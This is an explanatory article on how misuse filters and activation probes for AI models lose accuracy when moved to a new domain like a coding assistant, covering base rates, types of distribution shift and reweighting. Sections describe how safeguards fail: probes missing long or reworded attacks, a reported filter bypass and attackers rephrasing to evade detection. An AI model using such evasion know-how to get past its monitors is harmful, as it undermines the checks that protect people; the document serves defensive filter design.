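# Adapting a harmful-request classifier to a new deployment domain without labelled benign examples

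## Why a misuse filter loses accuracy in a new product

A misuse filter is a classifier that scores requests to an AI system, or whole exchanges with it, and flags those that look harmful. Companies that offer chatbots and coding tools to the public run such filters alongside the main model. Depending on the product, a flag may block the answer, send the request to a weaker model or refer the exchange to a human reviewer. Developers train the filter on requests from a particular setting, the source domain, that have been labelled harmful or benign. Companies often then use the filter in a different setting, the target domain, when they launch a new product or gain a new kind of customer. Accuracy usually drops as a result. The drop is hard to measure because doing so requires labelled requests from the target domain, especially benign ones, and a company seldom has them at launch.

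Some filters are language models fine-tuned for the job. Others are probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of the language model they monitor and take very little compute to run. Either kind typically produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The system intervenes when σ(f(X) + b) > τ, where X is the activations that a request produces, f is the trained probe, b is a constant, σ maps f(X) + b into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold.

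A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more benign ones, and developers sometimes choose it deliberately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on one of its language models, describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the company chose to block so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

A company might train a filter on general chat and then use it on a coding assistant with the same threshold. In chat, people ask for recipes, essay feedback and medical explanations, and occasionally for help with something dangerous. In the coding assistant, they kill processes, inject dependencies, scan their own ports and paste in whole files of other people's code. Words associated with harm in chat are ordinary in these requests. The harmful requests also differ, in that fewer involve threats or poisons and more involve ransomware.

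Coding is also a difficult domain to adapt to because many of its benign requests are hard negatives, meaning that they closely resemble harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful cyber prompts look very much like requests from security defenders, and somewhat like everyday coding requests. Anthropic's published list of what its cyber filter should block classes reverse-engineering malware as benign but debugging malware as prohibited. Penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a client's systems with permission, falls in between. The legitimate case differs from the criminal one in who is asking and with whose authority, and the text of a request may not reveal either.

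Anthropic ran into this problem in June 2026, when it retrained its cyber filter after researchers at Amazon had found a way around it. The new version stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. The filter had changed rather than the product, but the extra false alarms occurred where one would expect from the example. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* similarly warns users of Codex, the company's coding assistant, that its filter may occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

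### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags. The false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of benign requests that it flags. Prevalence, for which the usual symbol is π, describes the traffic and not the filter: it is the share of requests that are harmful. From these follow the two numbers that reviewers feel day to day, the flag rate (the share of all requests that the filter flags, rightly or wrongly) and precision (the share of flagged requests that really are harmful):

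flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR

precision = (π × recall) / flag rate

Suppose the filter had a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.05% on chat, and the coding assistant receives a million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful and 999,000 are benign. If both rates stay the same in the coding assistant, the filter catches 900 harmful requests and raises about 500 false alarms, for a precision of about 64%. If recall stays the same but the FPR rises to 1%, the filter still catches 900 harmful requests but raises about 9,990 false alarms, and precision falls to about 8%. A reviewer would then have to open about twelve flagged requests, on average, to find one harmful one, even though the filter still passes 99% of benign requests.

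Prevalence matters as much as the FPR. In the rows below, recall stays at 90% while prevalence and the FPR vary. The first row uses a nearly balanced pool, like those researchers train on.

| Harmful requests per million | FPR | Catches | False alarms | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470,000 | 1% | 423,000 | 5,300 | 42.8% | 98.8% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 1.09% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 900 | about 500 | 0.14% | 64% |
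| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 1.01% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 0.06% | 15% |

With an FPR of 1%, a filter can look almost perfect on the balanced pool and be nearly useless where one request in ten thousand is harmful. The formula also gives the FPR needed for a target precision. At a prevalence of 0.1% and 90% recall, the FPR must be about 0.09% or lower for half of the flags to be correct, and about 0.01% or lower for nine in ten.

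OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) notes the same effect in screening for rare diseases: when an illness affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The effect can also reverse a ranking of detectors. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of software that spots AI-generated images, an ensemble of detectors had 9.4 times the false positive rate of a single detector. At a prevalence of 1%, the ensemble's precision was 13%, compared with 57% for the single detector.

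A loss of recall is harder to notice on a dashboard because it barely changes the flag rate. If recall in the coding assistant halved to 45% while the FPR stayed at 1%, then in every million requests the filter would miss 450 more harmful ones, but the flag rate would fall only from 1.09% to 1.04%.

### How far the error rates move

The jump in false positive rate from 0.05% to 1% is hypothetical, but experiments have produced jumps of that size. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious. The ordinary test used prompts from the same datasets as the training data. The stricter test used a dataset that had been left out of training entirely, which reasonably approximates launching in a new product.

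Fomin summarised performance with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 in the ordinary test to 0.912 in the strict one. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Results on individual datasets are more informative about deployment. The Enron archive is a large collection of office emails, all benign in this benchmark. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of a separate batch of Enron emails when others from the archive were in its training data, and 17.4% when the archive was left out. At the same threshold, a probe trained without Dolly, a set of plain questions and instructions, flagged only 0.4% of it. An FPR of 17.4% in the coding assistant would mean about 174,000 false alarms per million requests. Recall also varied widely.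 The probe caught 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that it had not trained on.

Fomin grants that a test on public datasets may overstate or understate the accuracy loss in any particular deployment. Still, reports from companies that run filters on live traffic support the same conclusion. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI built its moderation filter. They found that models trained on public text datasets did poorly on the company's own traffic, and they attribute this to differences in form. The real prompts were usually much longer and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate, whereas much of the public data came from Wikipedia and Twitter.

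Prompt length also caused problems for Kramár and colleagues, whose earlier probe designs, trained on short prompts, failed on long ones. Training on long prompts instead would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results. A coding assistant receives many long prompts because users paste in files and logs.

Length is only one thing that can differ. The mix of requests may also change, as may the share that are harmful, what harmful or benign requests look like, or the rule for what counts as harmful. Each of these changes needs a different remedy.

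### How rare harmful requests are

The worked example assumed that one request in a thousand is harmful. Published figures are scarce, and each measures something slightly different. The oldest are from OpenAI in 2022, when Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts (about one in 2,500) and threatening hate in 0.017% (about one in 5,900).

More recent figures are of the same order of magnitude or lower. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contained signs of psychosis or mania. These are signs of distress rather than misuse, but detecting them poses the same difficulty for a filter. The rate also depends on whether messages or users are counted. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is three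 times the share of messages, even though the message figure also included implicit signs.

The numbers are far smaller for biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models. The company later had a language model search the affected traffic, about 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and most of the rest came from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Contractors are not customers, the search covered only one subject, and it may have missed cases. Even so, the result suggests that a prevalence of 0.1% is much too high for the gravest kinds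 of harm.

Several other published numbers could be mistaken for the prevalence of harmful requests. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 of its bans on appeal (Anthropic, 2026), but a count of accounts doesn't show what share of requests were harmful. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This doesn't give the share either, because a session can contain many requests and some of the triggers are false alarms.

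None of these figures describes a coding assistant on its own. A deployer who moves a filter there has to guess π, the prevalence of harmful requests, and the filter's estimated precision depends heavily on that guess. In the table above, at an FPR of 0.05%, about two-thirds of flags are correct if the prevalence is 0.1%, but only about 15% are correct if it is 0.01%.

### What the deployer has to work with

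How much a deployer can do about all this depends on what data the new product has yielded. Four situations cover most cases.

| Data from the coding assistant | Typical circumstances | What the deployer can measure directly |
|---|---|---|
| None | Before launch | Nothing; error rates from chat are the only guide |
| Unlabelled traffic only | The first weeks after launch | The flag rate, and how the requests differ from chat |
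| Unlabelled traffic and some confirmed harmful requests | Investigators or hired attackers have found cases | The flag rate, and recall on the kinds of harm found so far |
| Confirmed harmful requests only | Attack exercises before launch, or a product whose ordinary traffic the company may not keep | Recall on the kinds of harm found so far |

None of the four rows includes the false positive rate (FPR), because measuring it requires requests that somebody has checked and found benign. Recall appears only with a qualification, because it is measured on confirmed cases, and the harm that nobody found may look different.

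Benign labels are scarce even when 999 requests in 1,000 are benign, because someone has to review requests to tell which ones are benign. A deployer could label all the traffic benign and be right 99.9% of the time, but the errors would fall where correct labels matter most for training. In the example with an FPR of 0.05%, 900 of the roughly 1,400 flagged requests are harmful, and a filter retrained to treat all 1,400 as benign would learn to let harmful requests through.

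One reason a new product lacks labelled benign examples is that it has no traffic to label before launch, yet its filter must work from the first day. A US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Less than three weeks later, the company brought the model back with a retrained filter that it knew would raise more false alarms in coding, and promised to refine it later. OpenAI uses different cyber safeguards in Codex and in its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the API safeguards as still being calibrated.

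Privacy also limits which conversations researchers can study. Laboratories usually cannot share real conversations with outside researchers, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, and even insiders work with only part of the traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They excluded business customers, the API and Codex (OpenAI's coding assistant) from all but one set of experiments.

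Measuring the FPR is also laborious. To show with 95% confidence that it lies below 0.05%, reviewers must label about 6,000 randomly chosen benign requests and find that the filter flags none of them. If it flags one, they need more than 9,000. The labelling also takes skill. Markov and colleagues needed detailed written instructions and regular sessions to settle borderline cases, and when OpenAI asked clinicians to judge model responses about mental health, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Reviewers for a coding assistant would need to know computer security and, often, who the user is.

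Existing training sets do not make up for the missing benign examples, because researchers tend to build them around collections of attacks and take the benign half from somewhere else. Of the 17 datasets Fomin had after merging two that overlapped, six were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A probe can score well on a combination of such datasets by learning which one a prompt came from, which does not help it in a new product.

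Public chat logs are the obvious substitute for real traffic, and a reasonable one when the product is a chat assistant. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data to train Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests. They set the threshold of an early version so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to predict how often OpenAI's models misbehave in production and came within a factor of about three on average. However, their errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehaviour most tied to tool use and long tasks as for the rest. They counted bad answers rather than harmful requests, but their result gives reason to doubt that a threshold tuned on WildChat would be accurate in a coding assistant.

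Domain adaptation is the branch of statistics that tries to make a classifier trained in one domain, the source, work in another, the target. It combines labelled source data with whatever data the target domain offers, and makes up for the missing target labels with an assumption about what the two domains share.

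## What changes between deployment domains

Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, define a domain as a probability distribution over inputs and labels together. For a misuse filter the input x is a request, and the label y is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is benign. The source domain is then P_S(x, y) and the target domain P_T(x, y). Any such distribution factors in two ways:

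P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y∣x) = P(y) × P(x∣y)

Here P(x) is the mix of requests, and P(y∣x) is the probability that a given request is harmful or benign. P(y) gives the prevalence of harmful requests, P(y = 1) = π, and P(x∣y) is the distribution of requests within the harmful or benign class. Each standard assumption in domain adaptation holds one of these factors fixed between the domains and lets the other factor in the same product vary.

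### The kinds of shift

Under **covariate shift**, the mix of requests changes (P_S(x) ≠ P_T(x)), but any given request keeps the same probability of being harmful (P_S(y∣x) = P_T(y∣x)). This can raise the false positive rate (FPR) enough to ruin a filter. Suppose that security-related requests make up 1% of chat traffic and 20% of a coding assistant's traffic. In both domains, 2% of them are harmful, compared with 0.01% of all other requests. The filter flags 5% of benign security-related requests and 0.01% of other benign requests. Moving from chat to coding then raises the prevalence of harmful requests from 0.03% to 0.41% and the FPR from 0.06% to 0.99%, although the filter treats each individual request the same way in both domains.

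P(y∣x) probably does not stay the same in the running example. A server's administrator and an intruder may use the same words to ask for a scan of its ports. If most of the coding assistant's customers are professional developers, that request is less often harmful there than in general chat. The assumption that P(y∣x) stays the same is more plausible if x includes the account's history as well as the text, because x then contains more of the information that determines the label.

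Under **label shift**, the prevalence of harmful requests changes (P_S(y) ≠ P_T(y)), but the distribution of requests within each class stays the same (P_S(x∣y) = P_T(x∣y)). Recall depends only on the distribution of harmful requests, and the FPR only on the distribution of benign ones, so both carry over from the source unchanged. Only the flag rate and the precision change, and a deployer can correct for the new prevalence by reweighting.

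Label shift might describe a coding assistant that receives a burst of familiar ransomware requests. It describes the move from chat to coding poorly, because benign coding requests would have to look, as a group, like requests for recipes and essay feedback. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) think the assumption fails in most practical applications. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, they propose a looser version, which requires only that some representation g(x) of the input have the same distribution within each class in both domains: P_S(g(x)∣y) = P_T(g(x)∣y). A representation that captured what the user wants to do and ignored the vocabulary might qualify. The condition does not guarantee a useful representation, though, because mapping every request to the same number also satisfies it.

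**Class-conditional shift** means that the harmful requests, the benign requests or both look different in the new domain: P_S(x∣y) ≠ P_T(x∣y) for at least one value of y. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* uses the shorter name "conditional shift". In the running example, benign requests shift from recipes to stack traces, and harmful requests shift from poisons to ransomware. The definition overlaps with that of covariate shift. In the numbers above, the FPR rose because security-related requests went from about 1% to about 20% of the benign class.

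**Policy shift** means that r_S(x) ≠ r_T(x) for some request x, where r_S(x) and r_T(x) are the labels that the source and target products' rules give to x. A consumer chat product may forbid all exploit code, meaning code that takes advantage of a security flaw, while an assistant sold to penetration testers allows it. No amount of traffic would reveal this difference, but the company wrote both rules, so its staff can compare them and relabel the source examples under the new one before training. The port-scanning case is harder because the people asking change while the rule stays the same.

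| Shift | What stays fixed | What may vary | From chat to the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(y∣x), the chance that a given request is harmful | P(x), the mix of requests | Doubtful where the text does not reveal who is asking |
| Label | P(x∣y), what each class looks like | P(y), the prevalence | Fails, since benign code does not look like benign chat |
| Class-conditional | Nothing, unless the deployer adds an assumption, such as that only one class has moved | P(x∣y), for one class or both | Occurs in both classes |
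| Policy | Nothing in particular, though the traffic itself may be the same | The rule, and with it P(y∣x) | Depends on the two products' written rules |

### Why unlabelled traffic cannot settle the labels

Suppose that 2% of requests to the coding assistant ask for exploit code and that the chat data contained no such requests. These requests could all be benign, because the users are professionals testing their own systems, or they could all be harmful. The chat data and the unlabelled traffic would be the same in either case, so we can't use them to tell which is true. Ten times as much traffic would make the 2% estimate more precise but wouldn't make the labels any less uncertain.

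The filter's results depend heavily on which labelling is right. The table below is for a million requests, of which 20,000 ask for exploit code. Of the other 980,000 requests, 0.1% are harmful, and the filter keeps a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05% across these 980,000.

| Filter's treatment of exploit code | Flag rate | If all of it is benign | If all of it is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
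| Flags all of it | 2.14% | 20,490 false alarms, precision 4% | 98 harmful requests missed, recall 99.5% |
| Flags none of it | 0.14% | 98 harmful requests missed, recall 90% | 20,098 harmful requests missed, recall 4% |

Each row's flag rate is the same whichever labelling is true, so the deployer, who can observe only the flag rate, cannot tell which labelling is correct.

Assuming covariate shift does not determine which labelling is correct either. The assumption is that P_T(y∣x) = P_S(y∣x), but the chat data contain no exploit requests from which to estimate P_S(y∣x), so both labellings satisfy it. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) therefore also requires overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source.

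Overlap is a strong assumption for text, because few long requests recur word for word. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that when possible inputs far outnumber the samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both domains' data, and any pattern of labels is then consistent with covariate shift. Their simplest example places inputs along a line, alternating between source inputs labelled 0 and target inputs labelled 1. Covariate shift holds, and the two sets of inputs nearly coincide. In each domain, some cut-off makes no errors, but the cut-off that is perfect on the source gets nearly every target input wrong. Hard negatives create a milder version of this problem for a filter, because they closely resemble harmful requests.

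In the example, no single classifier does well in both domains. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift guarantees success only if such a classifier exists and the two domains also have similar mixes of requests; either condition alone is not enough. The result applies to every algorithm that sees labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

Measuring the filter's accuracy faces the same obstacle as improving it. Garg and colleagues show that, for arbitrary classifiers, the available data determine accuracy on the target domain if and only if they determine P_T(y∣x), the probability of each label given the input in that domain. Knowing P_T(y∣x) would also be enough to construct the best possible classifier. Garg and colleagues also show that covariate shift and label shift can both fit the same data while implying different error rates.

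For example, suppose a filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% on a source pool in which half the requests are harmful. For simplicity, x records only whether the filter flags a request. In the target domain, the filter flags 2% of requests.

- Under label shift, recall and FPR carry over, so 0.02 = 0.9π + 0.01(1 − π). The prevalence is 1.1% and the precision 51%.
- Under covariate shift, a flagged request is as likely to be harmful as it was in the pool, so the precision is 99%. About 9% of the unflagged requests in the pool were harmful, and carrying that share over gives a prevalence of 11% and a recall of 18%.

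Both answers reproduce the 2% flag rate exactly. Most people would, with good reason, reject the second because they do not believe that 11% of a product's requests are harmful, but that belief comes from outside the data.

Unlabelled traffic can rule out label shift but not covariate shift. Under label shift, the target's requests are a blend of the source's harmful and benign requests in some proportion, so a sizeable group of requests with no counterpart in either class, such as the exploit code, refutes the assumption. Covariate shift is compatible with any mix of requests, so a deployer who assumes it relies entirely on judgement about the product.

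A classifier can respond to the ambiguity by returning several plausible labels when it is unsure. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct two target domains with the same inputs but different labels. They prove that any rule, even a randomised one, that uses no target labels and stays reliable for every class in both domains must return more labels than necessary in one of them. For a misuse filter, returning both labels would mean sending all the exploit requests to human reviewers as possibly harmful. This is prudent if the requests are harmful, but if they are benign it wastes 20,000 reviews per million requests.

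Knowing something more specific about the two domains may not always help. In an example from *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024), a simple feature of the input is known to predict the label in both domains, but the available data do not show which of two candidate features it is. The same problem would arise if a filter could separate its chat data equally well by vocabulary or by the user's apparent purpose.

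*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) has a more encouraging result for what it calls sparse joint shift, where only a few features change together with the label. Among requests that match on those features and the label, everything else has the same distribution as before. Under this assumption and a linear independence condition, unlabelled target data are enough to identify the labels' distribution. In a coding assistant, the few features might be prompt length and programming language, though someone would have to argue that nothing else about the requests had changed.

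Without an assumption that links the domains, a method can succeed only by luck. The assumption may be explicit or implicit in the algorithm's design, and it will be false in some settings. Kouw and Loog observe that every adaptive classifier fails in some problem setting.

### Tests on chat, code and long prompts

A Google experiment is close to the running example. Kramár and colleagues trained cyberattack probes for the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash on a small set of about 3,200 examples. The benign training data drew on random traffic from one Google surface (a product through which people use Gemini), while the benign validation and test data came from another. The researchers set each probe's threshold on validation data whose benign prompts were all non-coding, then applied it without adjustment to a test whose benign prompts were all coding.

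The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, Σ(w × error) / Σw. False positives on ordinary benign prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5 and false positives on hard negatives 2. The validation data contained only ordinary benign prompts and short attacks, so the weight of 2 applied only when they scored the finished probes.

Such weights implicitly assume a prevalence. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, weighting the FPR ten times as heavily as the miss rate treats one missed attack as about as bad as 100 false alarms. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the same weights treat a missed attack as about as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

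The thresholds worked fairly well on coding prompts. The design that the researchers selected for further work flagged 0.7% of benign coding prompts, and one found by an automated search flagged 0.1%. Both caught about 90% of short attacks. The difference in false positives still matters, because at an attack prevalence of 0.1%, the first design would have a precision of about 12% and the second about 47%. Earlier in the project, when missed attacks had a weight of only 1, the selected probe flagged just 0.21% of benign coding prompts but missed 16.7% of short attacks, compared with 8.6% under the final weights. The researchers raised the weight to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks.

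Hard negatives caused more false positives than ordinary code. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of short benign questions about security and 11.5% of benign multi-turn conversations about it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as the classifier, did worse, flagging 14.1% of the short questions and 19.7% of the conversations.

Prompt length hurt performance by far the most. The researchers made long test prompts by surrounding short coding requests and short attacks with entire code repositories. The benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

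| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging over the prompt | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Selected probe, trained on short prompts | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| A probe that takes maximum scores, trained on short prompts | 0.0% | 82.14% |

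The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages a score over all the tokens. If a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains a 200-token attack, only one in 4,500 of the averaged scores comes from the attack. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that look relevant, but its weights must sum to one across the prompt, so several hundred thousand harmless tokens can still outweigh the attack.

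Training on long prompts solved the problem at 22 times the cost. The selected probe solved most of it by computing weighted averages within sliding windows of ten tokens and reporting the highest, so a short attack keeps its score however much code surrounds it. But taking the maximum risks false positives on longer prompts, which have more chances to produce a stray high score. This is probably why the probe in the last row flagged most of the benign prompts.

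The attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 87.88% of long attacks but raised no false alarms on long benign prompts, so a deployer who monitored only false alarms would have seen no problem. The weighted error barely reflected this failure, at 3.53% compared with 2.38% for the probe also trained on long prompts. Covariate shift arguably holds here too, because an attack buried in a repository is harmful whether it arrives in chat or in a coding assistant. But the assumption doesn't help, because the short training prompts do not overlap with the long test prompts.

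The study is limited because its long prompts are synthetic and only 436 long attacks remained after the researchers removed those that overlapped with the training data. The reported error bars are also wide, so a difference of a point or two between probes means little, but a fall in misses from 88% to 1% is too large to doubt for that reason.

### Opposite failures in code and law

A new domain can lower a filter's recall or raise its false alarms, depending on the domain. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, text that tries to make a language model disregard its instructions. Prompt injection is narrower than misuse, but its detectors also screen requests before the model answers and make the same two kinds of error. For each of four fields (medicine, law, finance and code), the benchmark used 250 benign texts from a public collection that it used nowhere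 else, and 250 injections that a language model wrote in the field's vocabulary.

With the threshold fixed at 0.5, two of the detectors did well in medicine and finance, with recall of at least 98.8% and a false positive rate of at most 1.2%. The results for code and law were very different. DistilBERT is a small language model that Shire and Kim fine-tuned for the task, and the word-frequency model is a simple logistic regression.

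| Detector | Domain | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Code | 43.5% | 2.9% |
| DistilBERT | Law | 99.2% | 25.4% |
| Word-frequency model | Code | 91.6% | 0.4% |
| Word-frequency model | Law | 96.8% | 25.2% |

DistilBERT missed more than half of the injections in code, and both detectors flagged about a quarter of the benign texts in law. A deployer with only unlabelled traffic would probably notice the false positives in law, because if the filter flags a quarter of all requests and attacks are known to be rare, nearly all the flags must be false. The missed injections in code would be harder to notice, since they would hardly change the flag rate.

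DistilBERT's figures are averages over five training runs that differed widely, with standard deviations of 15 percentage points for recall in code and 20 for the FPR in law. The word-frequency model gave the same result every time, so its 25.2% is more reliable. Neither figure predicts how a classifier would perform in a real legal assistant, because the benign legal texts came from a collection of European Court of Human Rights material, which may differ a good deal from what lawyers type into a chatbot.

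To reduce false alarms, Shire and Kim also added 419 curated benign prompts that resemble attacks to the training data of DeBERTa, the most accurate of their own detectors. Its FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on benign test prompts written specially for the benchmark, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on benign prompts about security and related subjects from public chat and instruction collections. In tests with 100 to 419 added examples, the larger sets did no better on the public prompts.

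Moving the threshold could not have fixed the detector either. Before the extra training, 32% of all these benign test prompts scored above 0.9, well within the range expected for attacks. Shire and Kim chose the public prompts for their subject matter, so 31% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. The contrast between the two sets is more important, because it suggests that a company that writes its own benign examples for a coding assistant may fix the filter's behaviour on text like its own but barely change it on customers' text. Fomin likewise found, in tests on held-out datasets, that a probe's false alarms on one dataset poorly predict its false alarms on another.

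### Attackers who respond to the filter

The theorems above treat the target domain as something that exists independently of the filter. For harmful requests it does not, because some of the people who send them change their wording once the filter blocks them. *Performative Prediction* (2020) supplies a notation for this. D(θ) is the distribution that a model with parameters θ meets after its deployment. In the special case of strategic classification, a person whose natural input is x submits whichever input x′ maximises

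u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x)

where u is the benefit of submitting x′ to that model and c is the cost of changing x into x′. The label y does not change. For a misuse filter, the benefit is high if the request gets through, and the cost includes the effort of rewording and any loss in the usefulness of the answer. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) observes that adversarial attacks fit the same description.

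Deploying the filter changes the distribution of harmful requests, P_T(x∣y = 1), because users rephrase them to get past it. The label-shift assumption therefore fails for harmful requests even if the product, its customers and the prevalence stay the same. Benign users may also rephrase after a false alarm, or leave, but they have no reason to hide what they want.

The flag rate is harder to interpret when users adapt to the filter. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones, and the filter catches 900 of them and raises 500 false alarms. A third of the people it caught then find wording that passes, so in the next million requests it catches 600 harmful ones and misses 400. Recall has fallen from 90% to 60%, and the flag rate from 0.14% to 0.11%. The flag rate would have fallen by the same amount if those 300 people had given up instead. A deployer with only unlabelled traffic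 cannot distinguish deterrence from evasion, and may well see the lower flag rate as an improvement.

Kramár and colleagues had a language model disguise attack prompts by rewriting them, then checked that the rewritten versions still drew harmful answers. Their selected probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten prompts, compared with 8.6% of short, undisguised attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 20.7% of the rewritten prompts. The researchers concluded that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. The recall figures in *PIDS-Bench* come from tests with attackers who do not adapt, since they use a fixed set of strategies and get no feedback from the detector.

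Confirmed harmful requests also go out of date for this reason. A sample collected before launch, or caught by an earlier version of the filter, shows what attackers sent when they faced different obstacles. Retraining on newer requests helps until attackers respond to the retrained filter. *Performative Prediction* derives results about when repeated retraining stabilizes in strategic classification. Rewording a request takes attackers little effort, and whether a misuse filter would stabilize depends largely on how much effort it takes.

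### Requests that come from the same client

Real requests come in clusters, whereas Ben-David and colleagues, like most theorists of domain adaptation, assume that each request is an independent draw from its domain. *ServeGen* (2025) reports on a language-model service with 2,412 clients, each either an end user or an application built on the service. The top 29 clients sent 90% of the requests. Each of these large clients was stable in everything except how much it sent, and changes in their volume largely explained the changes in the overall traffic.

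*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin et al., 2026) found a similar concentration in 6.12 billion requests from about 315,000 users of one hosting platform. Most models, including many heavily used ones, got most of their traffic from relatively few users. Some of the heaviest users may be automated applications or agents. Both services cater to developers as well as individuals, so traffic to a consumer chat product is probably less concentrated. Traffic to a coding assistant may be closer to these figures, because one task can set off a long series of automated requests.

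Correlation makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. If a sample contains m requests from each client, and ρ is the correlation between two requests from the same client, the standard approximation for the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a classifier flags none of 6,000 benign requests, this shows that its FPR is below 0.05% only if the requests are independent. If they come from 300 clients with 20 requests each, and the correlation ρ between requests from the same client is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 570, and the same result shows only that the FPR is below about 0.5%.

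If each client's requests were all alike, the client shares in *ServeGen* imply that a random sample from that service, however large, would give no more information than about 36 independent requests. Real clients vary what they send, so the true figure is higher, but it may still be far below the number of requests that reviewers have labelled.

Correlation can also inflate a filter's test results, because near-copies of one client's requests may land in both the training data and the test data. Shire and Kim guarded against a similar leak by assigning every paraphrase of an example to the same part of their data. A deployer can likewise assign all of a client's requests to either the training data or the test data.

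A single client can also change the error rates. If a company sends 3% of the coding assistant's requests from one benign template and the filter flags that template, the FPR rises by about three percentage points when the company signs up and falls back when it leaves. A few accounts may send most of the harmful requests, in which case recall depends on whether the filter recognises a handful of patterns.

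The mix also changes over longer periods. In the year that Nixon and colleagues studied, inputs grew longer and outputs shorter, and the number of models in daily use rose from under 100 to more than 400 before settling somewhat lower. Unlabelled traffic sampled in a product's first weeks therefore represents only its earliest clients, and a filter adapted to that sample may need adapting again when larger clients join.

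## Reweighting source data to match the new domain

A deployer who assumes label shift or covariate shift can use the labelled chat data to approximate the coding assistant's traffic by giving some examples more weight than others. An example's weight depends only on whether it is harmful under label shift, and only on the request itself under covariate shift.

### Correcting a score for a new prevalence

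The scores of a well-calibrated filter are probabilities: of the source requests that score 0.99, 99% are harmful. Bayes' rule splits the odds that a request x is harmful into two factors:

P(y = 1∣x) / P(y = 0∣x) = [P(x∣y = 1) / P(x∣y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The likelihood ratio, P(x∣y = 1) / P(x∣y = 0), compares how common the request is among harmful requests and among benign ones. Label shift leaves it unchanged, so only the prior odds, π / (1 − π), differ between the domains. Dividing the target's version of the equation by the source's cancels the likelihood ratio and gives the prior correction:

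target odds = source odds × [π_T / (1 − π_T)] ÷ [π_S / (1 − π_S)]

Suppose half of the training set is harmful, so the source's prior odds of harm are 1 to 1. A request that scores 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1. If 0.1% of requests in the target domain are harmful, the prior odds there are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 99 to 999, a probability of about 9%.

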